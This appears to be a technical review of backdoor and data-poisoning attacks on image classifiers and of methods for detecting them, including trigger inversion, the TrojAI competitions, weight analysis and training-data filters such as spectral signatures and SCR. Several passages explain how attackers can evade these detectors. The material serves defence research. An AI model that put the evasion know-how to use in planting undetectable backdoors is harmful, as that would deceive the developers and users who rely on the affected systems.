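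Checking each class separately would not have exposed the backdoored digit classifiers. In the attack that changed every digit to the next one up, the error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.2 percentage points for any digit, and it fell for four of the ten digits.

Poisoning is easier to catch with an accuracy test when the trigger is hard for the network to learn. When Wenger and colleagues used earrings as the trigger, accuracy on clean photographs fell from 100% to 63% in one type of network. The network often mistook people without earrings for the target person. The researchers think it had learned to associate ordinary facial features, rather than the earrings, with the false label.

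### Objects that resemble the trigger

Other objects may look like a physical trigger, a problem that a pattern of pixels can avoid. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with hats and headbands among the most likely to do so. The researchers note that such mistakes could make the owner suspicious, perhaps even before the network goes into use.

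The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories triggered it only about 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs, so the network learned that glasses alone did not indicate the target person. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new networks, all 15 pairs triggered the backdoor every time.

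An attacker can make a backdoor less likely to respond to objects other than its trigger. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people wearing one of five other bandanas to the training data, and the bandana backdoor then responded to far fewer of the other accessories, though still to some. In the red-collar data set, cats in blue or green collars might have the same effect without any effort by the attacker, if the data set contains enough of them.

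A backdoor meant to respond to red collars could be much easier to notice if collars of other colours also set it off. Suppose that 5% of cats wear a collar of another colour and half of these set off the backdoor. Accuracy on cats would then fall by 2.5 percentage points, a far larger drop than red collars alone would cause, but it would show up only if the test set included such cats. One type of network with a backdoor triggered by a bandana was 100% accurate on test photographs of people without the trigger objects.

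### Testing the right group

A tester can also choose a feature, divide the test set by its value, and compare the accuracy of each group, as D'Amour and colleagues describe. A tester who thought of red collars could expose the red-collar backdoor in minutes with three correctly labelled examples. If a network without the backdoor misclassifies 3% of cats and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets three particular cats wrong is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000.

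Guessing that the trigger is a red collar is much harder. A tester with a list of 1,000 features, such as "collar", "red" and "sofa", would have about 500,000 pairs to check. If each pair matched three cats, even a network that hadn't been tampered with would misclassify all three by chance for about 13 of the pairs. The tester could rule out these false alarms by taking new photographs for each suspicious pair, but the trigger might be a combination of three features, or something that isn't on the list.

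Medical researchers face a similar problem even without an attacker. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important groups of images, which the overall scores did not show. These groups were often rare or badly labelled, as the collared cats would be. According to *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), identifying the groups at risk takes extensive knowledge of how people will use the system and what images it will receive. A doctor may know which kinds of tumour are easy to miss, but someone who knows cats would have no reason to suspect red collars.

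One way around this is to look for patterns in the mistakes. If a network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 pictures and ten of those show cats in red collars, someone who looked through all 200 might notice the collars. This is probably the easiest useful check for a trigger that occurs naturally. It fails if the test labels are poisoned, because the wrong answers then count as correct.

Programs can also group similar pictures and compare the classifier's scores on each group. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that this can reveal gaps in medical image classifiers even when nobody has named the groups. But it is hard to tell how many gaps the programs miss, because real data sets have no list of the true groups.

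An attacker can target a group of pictures that need not share any feature a person could name. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* grouped pictures by their representations in a trained network. With 126 poisoned pictures, it raised the error rate on one group in CIFAR-10 to 74%, while accuracy on other pictures stayed about the same. A tester working from a list of named features could easily miss such a group, though a program that happened to group the pictures in a similar way might find it.

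If the trigger is something like a bright pixel in a corner that is normally dark, no existing picture contains it. The tester would have to guess the pattern and add it to some pictures, or use a program that searches the trained network for it.

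## Why the tampering is hard to see inside the network

A person with black-box access to a classifier can only send it pictures and see its answers, while a person with white-box access has the network's file and can read every weight. But a rule such as "a red collar makes it a dog" isn't stored in any single weight. It depends on many weights working together, so the network is opaque even to someone who can read them all.

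You can tell little about what a weight does from its position in the list. The digit classifier of Gu and colleagues has a layer of 512 units. Swapping two of them, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change any of the classifier's answers. There are 512! ways to order the layer, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and training could produce any of them. Two developers who trained on the same poisoned photographs could therefore end up with the collar rule in different places.

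Researchers could look for tampering inside a network in three ways. They might read the rule directly from the weights, use a tool to turn the weights into something recognisable, such as a picture of a red collar, or run a program that flags the network as suspicious without showing why. They have had the most success with flagging.

### Units that respond to the trigger

The first layer of the digit classifier has 16 filters, each a five-by-five grid of weights that the network slides across the picture. These 400 weights are few enough to draw as small images and inspect. Gu and colleagues did this for the networks that labelled every triggered digit as the next one up, and some of the filters appeared to detect only the bright pixels in the corner.

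This was an easy case because the trigger was always the same few pixels in the same place, so a single small filter could match it, and because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They do not report whether someone who had never seen the trigger would have picked out the same filters.

The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. The network probably recognises the sticker by combining simpler features over several layers. A red collar also varies in size and angle, so a network would probably have to recognise it the same way.

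The sticker did leave a clear trace deeper in the network. The researchers averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer (the last layer made of such filters) over clean pictures, then over pictures with the sticker, and subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of units were active only when the sticker was present, while the rest hardly changed. The researchers strengthened these three groups to make the adapted Swedish network even less accurate on signs with the sticker.

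Finding the units took only a subtraction, but it required pictures with the trigger. A developer who suspected red collars could compare pictures of cats with and without them in the same way, although checking the network's answers for a few cats in red collars would be quicker. A developer who suspected no particular trigger wouldn't know which pictures to compare. Inactivity on ordinary pictures doesn't distinguish the trigger units from units that detect a rare but harmless object.

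### Tools that explain a network's answers

Many tools are meant to show why a network gave a particular answer. The most common kind, an attribution map, highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such tools can reveal a shortcut that the user does not know about.

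The researchers trained networks to judge the age of bones from X-rays of hands, to detect arthritis from X-rays of knees, and to recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the pictures of one class a signal, which was a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class. This percentage is in effect an attack success rate, and it was below 10% in the clean networks used for comparison.

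When a picture contained the tag, attribution maps usually highlighted it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 is high. Across four methods and three tasks, the average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88. But the maps also highlighted the tag in clean networks that did not use it, with scores from 0.41 to 0.81. For one method on dog breeds, the clean network's maps scored higher than those of the network that relied on the tag (0.76 against 0.71), so a user could easily have blamed the wrong network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

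To imitate a user who has never seen the signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for pictures without it. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone, but their results don't clearly support this. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. Two clean networks might differ just as much, though, and the scores are hard to interpret without that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to reveal an unknown shortcut, but a developer with only one network has no clean one to compare it with.

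A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, gives more direct evidence. They looked at a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew about possible shortcuts beforehand.

People who did not know about the shortcut gave a network that relied on it a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with them. The explanations made them slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Among people who did know, only TCAV explanations lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, so a developer would have to think of testing red collars before using it on the red-collar network.

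### Tools that draw the trigger

Feature synthesis does not need pictures that contain the trigger. A program starts with random pixels, or with a generator of realistic images, and repeatedly adjusts the image to push the network's output towards a chosen class. If a red collar makes the network classify images as "dog", something like a red collar might appear in the image synthesized for that class.

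In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 50-layer ImageNet classifier in which they had planted 12 backdoors. Four had a pasted patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face or a green star. Another four responded to a change in the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of elephant skin. The last four closely resemble the red collar. For these, the researchers found training pictures that happened to contain a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a doughnut, and changed only their labels, for example labelling pictures with a fork "cicada". Each of these four backdoors used about 1 in 1,500 training pictures.

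The backdoors triggered by ordinary objects worked on 31% to 43% of test pictures, compared with 82% to 100% for those triggered by patches and styles. All 12 backdoors together lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools on pictures that already contained a patch, measuring how well each tool's map matched the patch's position. Most struggled to do better than a simple program that highlights edges.

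The researchers then tested nine synthesis tools, two of them their own. For each backdoor, each tool made 100 images aimed at the target class, and the researchers kept the ten that worked best on the network. They showed these to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, one group for each tool and one that saw the images from all nine. Each person tried to pick the real trigger from a list of eight, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall, and none helped with the style triggers. The best tools were the researchers' own two and an earlier one that also used an image generator.

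The best results were well above guessing, so the images contained useful information. But the task was far easier than a real inspection. The participants knew that a trigger existed and had it on a list of options, and the tools were given the target class. An inspector without this information would have to look at ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and notice something odd in one set. Casper and colleagues also point out that networks tend to learn planted backdoors very strongly, which may make them easier to find than natural faults.

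### Searching for the smallest trigger

A program can flag a network as tampered with without producing anything a person would recognise. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, only has to measure how much pictures must change before the network puts them all in a given class. Making a clean network label every picture a dog should take a large change, but a small patch may be enough if the network has a backdoor for that class.

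This kind of search is called trigger inversion. For a candidate class *t*, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask *m* and a pattern Δ that minimise

Σₓ ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mΔ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 0, the picture *x* is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces the picture. The first term is the loss of the network *f* when *t* is treated as the correct label for every altered picture. The second is the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its numbers, and λ sets how much size matters. The program adjusts the mask and pattern step by step, as training adjusts the weights, but keeps the weights fixed. It needs some clean pictures, but not the training set or the real trigger.

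The program repeats the search for every class, which gives it one mask size per class, and then checks whether any mask is unusually small. It takes the median size and the median distance from that median, called the MAD. The anomaly index of a class with mask size *s* is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a count of standard deviations when the mask sizes follow a bell curve. A class counts as a likely target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

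Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 65, 72, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88 and 90. The median is 79 and the median absolute deviation is 6.5. The class with a mask of 12 has an index of about 7, so the program flags it. The next smallest, at 65, has an index of 1.5.

This test cannot work on a classifier with two classes. The two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, and that distance is also the MAD, so both indices are 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however different the sizes are. To judge whether the red-collar network's "dog" mask was suspiciously small, a developer would need to compare it with masks from other cat-and-dog classifiers.

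The standard search looks for one pattern that changes the network's label for pictures of every class, but a collar rule might apply only to cats. Finding that rule may require a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000. The search also keeps the mask in one position, while a collar's position varies between photographs. It might find some other small pattern that makes the network label cats as dogs, or might need a mask too large to look suspicious.

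Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is small and always looks much the same. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture is harder for it to find, because the pattern's mask is large. TABOR, a later method that further restricts the trigger's shape and size, was among the least helpful tools in the study by Casper and colleagues. They reproduced its earlier success with triggers of a few pixels, but it did badly on their larger ones.

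Several research groups have tried to relax the assumption. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US research programme, describes FeatureRE, which searches the network's representations as well as the pixels. It can find triggers such as a change of image style, and it identified backdoored networks with 93% accuracy in tests on several data sets and attacks. Another method, K-Arm, concentrates on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest and cuts search time by 62% to 99%.

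Attackers can also adapt to trigger inversion, which searches in small steps and so depends on the network responding smoothly to patterns close to the trigger. The GRASP attack changes how the network responds near the trigger, and its designers found that it evaded this kind of search. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test.

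STRIP, another well-known method, checks pictures while the network is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several others and looks at how much the network's answers vary. Blending an ordinary cat picture with pictures of cats and dogs should produce uncertain or changing answers. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the answer may be "dog" every time. STRIP measures this with entropy and flags pictures for which it is unusually low. Entropy is about 0.69 when the network gives each of the two classes a probability of 50% and about 0.06 when it gives one of them 99%.

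This method doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, but it can detect the tampering only once someone uses the trigger. It also depends on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. A small collar might fade too much in the blend, and a rule that applies only to cats might stop working when the other picture shows a truck.

### The TrojAI competitions

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software that could detect backdoors before anyone used a network. Its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, ran a series of competitions. The organisers trained many networks, some clean and some with backdoors, and gave the teams a labelled sample. The teams wrote detectors, which NIST tested on networks the teams had not seen. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme concentrated on finished networks because their buyers often can't see the training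 data. A developer who has the data can also search the training pictures.

The organisers at first judged detectors mainly by their cross-entropy loss, and later switched to the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the AUC of trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds, by the institution that led each team.

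| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | n/a | n/a |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | n/a | n/a | 0.86 |

The best detectors clearly worked without the training data or the trigger, but an AUC of 0.91 still leaves many errors. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with this AUC could catch about 83% of backdoored networks while wrongly flagging about 17% of clean ones. Those error rates might be acceptable if half of the networks had a backdoor. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the detector would flag about 200 clean networks for every backdoored one it caught.

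### Reading the weights with another classifier

Weight analysis, the other main approach in TrojAI, does not run the network on any pictures. A typical detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight, and feeds them to a second classifier trained on sample networks labelled "clean" or "backdoored". The detector can examine a new network quickly, but it gives only a suspicion score and no trigger that would confirm the result.

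Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach of the programme, particularly for larger networks. But weight analysis did better on the image classifiers in the September 2022 round. A simple linear classifier applied directly to the weights reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger inversion. The choice of features made a large difference, since weight analysis based on histograms of the weights reached only 0.68 in the same round.

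The linear classifier had favourable conditions. It learned from 288 sample networks. The TrojAI organisers typically made their networks by adapting publicly available trained ones, so weights in the same position tended to have the same role across networks. The best version of the classifier also subtracted the weights of a reference network, leaving mostly the changes made by later training.

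When networks start from random weights, that correspondence disappears. On small digit classifiers trained this way, the same detector had an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Sorting the weights in each layer by size discards their positions but makes different networks comparable, and it raised the AUC to 0.87. For classifiers of German traffic signs, the AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting made the detector worse where the positions had been informative. For one type of network from the September 2022 round, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80. A user would therefore need to know something about how a network was trained before choosing between the two versions.

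The biggest practical obstacle is probably that someone has to train many sample networks, both clean and backdoored, that resemble the suspicious one. In a test on small pictures of clothes, 20 sample networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the detector still worked when the sample networks had a different trigger from the ones it was examining. But those networks had only three or five layers. Reese and colleagues held the data set and trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as the networks grew. A backdoor in a larger network can be spread over many small changes to the weights, though the researchers warn that other differences between the networks may explain part of the effect.

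Detectors also became too specialised. The organisers ran detectors built for each of three image rounds on the networks from the other two. Detectors that did well on the August 2020 networks did somewhat worse on the December networks and mostly poorly on those from February 2021. One team's later detectors did better on networks from other rounds. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can't rely on a detector's score from its own round.

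One form of weight analysis can work without any sample networks. If a trigger works on every kind of picture, the network has to assign a much wider range of representations to the target class than to the other classes. The target class therefore tends to have unusually large positive weights in the last layer. The detector adds up each class's weights in that layer and checks whether one total stands out. Like the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, this method does not work with only two classes, and a trigger that works only on pictures of cats should leave a weaker sign than one that works on every kind of picture.

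### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some clean networks look as if they have a backdoor. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass may classify other animals as cows when they stand in a field. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". An attacker can exploit them like planted backdoors, and trigger inversion can also find them, because it searches for any small change that moves pictures into one class.

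These weaknesses caused many false alarms in the August 2020 round. A method called Ex-Ray tries to filter them out by checking whether a suspected trigger relies on the ordinary differences between two classes. It first finds the smallest set of units that distinguishes, say, cats from dogs. Swapping those units' activations between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog should also swap the network's answers. Ex-Ray then finds the units that the trigger relies on. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural rather than as evidence of tampering.

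Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another detector by 17% to 41%. However, an attacker might exploit Ex-Ray's filter by choosing a trigger that resembles a normal difference between the classes. For example, a red collar could become a normal difference between dogs and cats if many of the dogs in the training set wore one and very few of the cats did.

### Whole classes with the wrong label

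All these searches assume that the attacker has taught the network to respond to a trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker adds pictures of something the classifier has no label for to the training set, and gives them all the label of a known class. In a classifier for cats and dogs, these might be photographs of foxes labelled "dog". The network learns to classify foxes as dogs, and a test set containing only cats and dogs can't reveal this.

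Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing one of the ten classes (the hidden class) from the list of answers and relabelling all its training pictures as one of the other nine (the target class). They did this for all 90 combinations. On average, the networks put 93.4% of new pictures from the hidden class into the target class. Accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks. The relabelled pictures were a large share of the training set, 5,000 out of 50,000.

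Neural Cleanse had an AUC of only 0.60 on these networks. This is unsurprising because there is no small patch to find, and turning a picture of a truck into one of a frog takes a large change. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, another standard collection, its AUC was 0.36. The researchers counted a detection only if the method also named the right target class, which makes low scores more likely, so this result is not necessarily worse than guessing.

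Their own detector searches for a picture that the network confidently puts in a known class although its representation resembles none of them. The developer needs 30 clean pictures of each known class. From these, the program works out which features the network uses to recognise each class. It then starts with a random picture *z* and adjusts it to minimise

C(z) + βH(z)

where C(z) measures how closely the picture's representation resembles those of the known classes, H(z) is the entropy of the network's answer, and β sets the balance between them. The program does this from 64 random starting points, discards the results about which the network is unsure, and keeps the one with the lowest C. If that value is low enough, the program flags the network and names the class as the target.

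The detector reached an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet. Each test included only ten clean networks, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The AUC also depended somewhat on β, ranging from 0.81 to 0.89 across the six values that the researchers tried on CIFAR-10.

When adjusted to favour smooth shapes, the program can also produce pictures that suggest what the hidden class was. For networks with a hidden aeroplane class, it often drew crosses like a body and wings. For hidden ships it drew triangles like sails, and for hidden cats something like a cat's face. These pictures come closer to showing the tampering than a suspicion score does, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether people who didn't already know the hidden class could name it.

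The method would probably miss the red-collar rule. A fox can differ from both cats and dogs in ways the network represents clearly, but a cat in a red collar has nearly all the features of an ordinary cat. A search that avoids everything resembling a known class would therefore avoid the collared cats too.

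## How well poisoned pictures can be found in the training data

A developer who has the training pictures can search them for poisoned ones instead of looking for traces of the attack in the finished network. Removing enough of the poisoned pictures before training prevents the backdoor, and the developer can do this without knowing the trigger.

### Inspection by people

One person viewing a picture every second could check the 20,000 cat and dog photographs in about five and a half hours. A billion pictures would take almost 32 years without a break, or about 140 years of eight-hour working days. A large company could still afford this, since 300 people would finish in about six months. Whether they would notice the poisoned pictures depends on the type of poison.

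Zeng and colleagues tested how well people can find poisoned pictures, using 48 professional labellers from three companies. Each labeller looked through 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and marked those that seemed altered or wrongly labelled. The tests covered 16 attacks, with three labellers for each.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
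| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Pictures and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Pictures only | 5 | over 86% |

The professionals were hardly better than chance at spotting altered pictures with correct labels. They marked 9.1% of the clean pictures as poisoned, and someone who marked a tenth of all the pictures at random would miss 90% of the altered ones. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people would probably make fewer mistakes with full-size photographs of cats and dogs.

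At these rates, inspecting the red-collar data set would find about 92 of the 100 false labels and raise about 1,800 false alarms. If the developer then corrects the 92 labels, only 8 of the 105 collared cats are still labeled "dog", and the best answer for the group is "cat" again. If the developer deletes the 92 photographs instead, 13 collared cats remain, 8 of them labeled "dog". The false labels would still outnumber the correct ones, although a network is less likely to learn a rule from so few pictures.

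Mistakes by inspectors can also spoil automatic detectors, because many of these compare the training data with a trusted reference set. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that uses 100 trusted pictures. It found 99.95% of the BadNets pictures when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. If 1% of a data set is clean-label poison and inspectors miss 86% of it, a random 100 pictures that passed inspection would include at least one poisoned picture about 60% of the time.

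Zeng and colleagues therefore wrote a program to choose the trusted pictures. It searches for a split of the data where a network trained on one part has a high loss on the other, because a network trained only on clean pictures should do badly on poisoned ones. In their tests, every picture it chose was clean under a wide range of attacks.

### Looking for pictures that stand apart

Many automatic detectors examine the network's representations of the training pictures. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspicious data, so that it learns the backdoor. Such a network would answer "dog" both for a real dog and for a mislabelled cat in a red collar, but for different reasons, and the difference should show in the representations. For each class, the program then takes four steps:

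1. It collects the representation R(xᵢ) of every picture with that label and subtracts their average, R̄.
2. It finds the direction *v* in which the representations vary most.
3. It gives each picture the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)², which is high if the picture lies far from the average in that direction.
4. It removes the pictures with the highest scores.

The developer has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the program removes one and a half times that number from each class. The developer then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures.

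The direction of greatest variation can reveal the poison because a separate group of pictures adds variation of its own. If a share ε of a class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation is a distance *d* from the average clean one, the poison adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance in the direction between the two averages. The "dog" class in the red-collar example has 10,000 dogs and 100 mislabelled cats, so ε is about 1%. Suppose that the dogs' representations have a standard deviation of 1 in the direction where they vary most. The collared cats would then have to be about 10 units away from the dogs to add as much variance as the dogs already have. If 10% of the class were poisoned, about 3.3 units would be enough.

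Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if d² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. For the collared cats, that means a distance of about 25σ. The researchers did not look for the smallest constant that makes the proof work, so the real requirement may be much lower, but rare poison is still harder to find.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In one test, they added poisoned pictures of cars to the "cat" class. This barely changed the length of the average representation, from 89.4 to 89.7, but it raised the largest singular value, which measures the variation along *v*, from 1,017 to 1,884. The same calculation on the raw pixels could not detect the poison, because ordinary pictures differ too much from one another.

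The program removed every poisoned picture in nine of the 16 main tests, which added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to the target class. Removing most of the poisoned pictures can also be enough. In the worst case, the program missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% measured on a clean network.

To achieve this, the program also removes many clean pictures. The developer does not know the target class, so the program removes pictures from all ten. With a limit of 250 poisoned pictures, it removes 375 from each class, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%, so CIFAR-10 evidently has more pictures than the classifier needs. Removing this many might do more harm in a data set with only a few examples of each rare case.

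*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that also examines one class at a time. A program reduces each picture's last-layer activations to a few numbers, then splits the pictures into two groups by how similar those numbers are. The groups tend to be about the same size in a clean class, but in a poisoned class one is usually much smaller and contains the poisoned pictures.

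The developer can check a suspicious group by training a new network without it. If the new network puts most of the group in another class, the labels are probably false. A person can also view the whole group at once as a mosaic of small pictures. In the researchers' test on traffic signs, the mosaic for one group labelled "speed limit" plainly showed stop signs with a yellow note on them. A mosaic of 100 cats in red collars, all labelled "dog", would be just as obvious and much quicker to check than 20,000 separate photographs.

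### When the poison does not stand apart

Both methods assume that poisoned pictures form a separate group among the pictures with the same label. When they do, detection can be very accurate. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test on chest X-rays in which 471 poisoned pictures made up 28% of the target class. Over five training runs, clustering found between 466 and 471 of them and flagged no clean pictures. On clean CIFAR-10 data, however, the tool combining both methods could flag about 3% of the pictures, depending only on the random numbers used in training.

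The assumption that poisoned pictures have unusual representations fails for some clean-label attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures detector on its own poisoned pictures, which are designed to have nearly the same representations as other pictures. Of 800 pictures, 100 were poisoned, and the detector was told which class to search and allowed to flag 135. It found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case.

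Unequal class sizes also make poisoned pictures harder to find. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one class of CIFAR-10 larger than the other nine and used it as the target class. The table shows how much of the BadNets poison each method found.

| Size of the largest class compared with the others | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 55.6% | 56.1% |
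| 100 times | 29.7% | 39.2% |

Against the clean-label attack Narcissus, both methods found less than 10% of the poisoned pictures in the milder case and none in the more extreme one. Tran and colleagues got much better results, but they used classes of equal size. Classes in real data sets often differ in size, so the earlier results probably overstate how well the method works in practice.

Lin and colleagues propose a detector that judges each picture on its own by adding random noise to it several times and measuring how much the network's probabilities change. A strong trigger tends to keep the answer the same despite the noise, so the detector flags pictures whose probabilities change unusually little. It sets the cutoff using trusted pictures. A theorem bounds the share of clean pictures it will flag at about 6% with the researchers' usual settings and 100 trusted pictures.

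In the experiments, the share was often higher, reaching 31% in one case. One possible reason is that the network had been trained on the pictures under inspection but not on the trusted ones, and networks tend to give steadier answers for pictures they were trained on. The theorem assumes that clean pictures in both groups behave alike.

### SCR

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the best results on the usual test collections. Its detector is designed to account for ordinary differences between pictures before it looks for poison. Pictures of dogs, for example, differ in breed, pose and background, so a white poodle on a sofa may be far from the average dog picture without being suspicious.

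The developer supplies 30 trusted pictures of each class and trains a network on the suspicious data. For each training picture with representation *h*, the program finds the blend of trusted pictures with the same label that comes closest to it. In symbols, it chooses weights αⱼ that minimise

‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²

where the hⱼ are the representations of the trusted pictures, the weights are at least zero and add up to 1, and the second term discourages the program from relying on just a few of them. The poodle might come out as a blend of several white dogs and several dogs indoors. What the blend cannot explain, *r* = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, is called the residual.

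A large residual does not prove that a picture is poisoned, because 30 pictures can't represent every kind of dog. But unusual dogs should differ from the blends in many ways, while cats in red collars should all differ in a similar way. For each class, the program estimates whether a group of residuals has shifted in the same direction, and by how much. It flags a class only if its shift is far larger than those of the other classes. Within a flagged class, it scores each picture by how far its residual extends in the shared direction, and uses the trusted pictures to set the score above which a picture is suspicious.

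Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, eight with false labels and four with correct ones. They used only nine of these on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), because the other three did not work well enough there. They compared SCR with eight other detectors. The table gives the average share of poisoned pictures that four of the detectors found, followed by the share of clean pictures they flagged.

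| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| SPECTRE | 85.95% / 3.09% | 65.58% / 0.59% | 66.13% / 0.29% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17% / 5.01% | 68.82% / 5.05% | 77.82% / 5.04% |
| Confusion Training | 80.27% / 2.84% | 61.95% / 1.31% | 87.00% / 1.23% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and the researchers even gave it the target class and the number of poisoned pictures. SAM-Beatrix looks for unusual combinations of activations. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean pictures during training, so that the network fits the clean data poorly but still fits the poison.

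On every data set, each of the eight older detectors found less than 80% of the poisoned pictures for at least one attack. Confusion Training, for example, found all of them when an attack that uses meaningful features as triggers targeted CIFAR-10, but none when the same attack targeted Tiny ImageNet. SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned pictures in every test. After the developers removed the flagged pictures and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three data sets.

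Both of SCR's main ideas seem to matter. Replacing the individual blends with the average trusted picture of each class reduced the share of poison found on Tiny ImageNet to 44%. Without the comparison between classes, the detector still found nearly all the poison but flagged 47% to 63% of the clean pictures.

That comparison is also SCR's main weakness. SCR assumes a single target class, so if an attacker poisoned many classes, none might stand out. Like the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, it also cannot work with only two classes, because both are always equally far from the median. So the developer in the red-collar example would get no warning, however clearly the collared cats stood out. Leaving out the comparison would bring back the many false alarms.

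The attacks in the test also differ from the red-collar attack in that they all alter pictures, while the dishonest labeller changes only labels. TaCT is perhaps the most similar, because its trigger works only on pictures from one source class, just as the collar rule applies only to cats. On CIFAR-10, SCR found 99.8% of the TaCT poison but flagged 5.9% of the clean pictures, its highest false-positive rate in any test.

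The number of trusted pictures needed grows with the number of classes. At 30 per class, CIFAR-10 needs 300, Tiny ImageNet 6,000 and ImageNet 30,000. Someone has to make sure that all of them are clean, which is hard when the poisoned pictures have correct labels. If a tenth of the target class were clean-label poison and people missed 86% of it, about three of the 30 trusted pictures in that class would be poisoned.

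### How many of the flags are right

A detector that finds 98% of the poison and flags 1% of the clean pictures sounds almost perfect, but many of its flags may be wrong, because there are so many more clean pictures than poisoned ones. If the poisoning rate is π and the detector flags a share *t* of the poisoned pictures and a share *f* of the clean ones, the share of correct flags is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

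When BadNets is used to poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, 500 pictures are poisoned and 49,500 are clean. SCR flagged 491 of the poisoned pictures (98.20%) and about 505 of the clean ones (1.02%), so slightly more than half of its flags were false.

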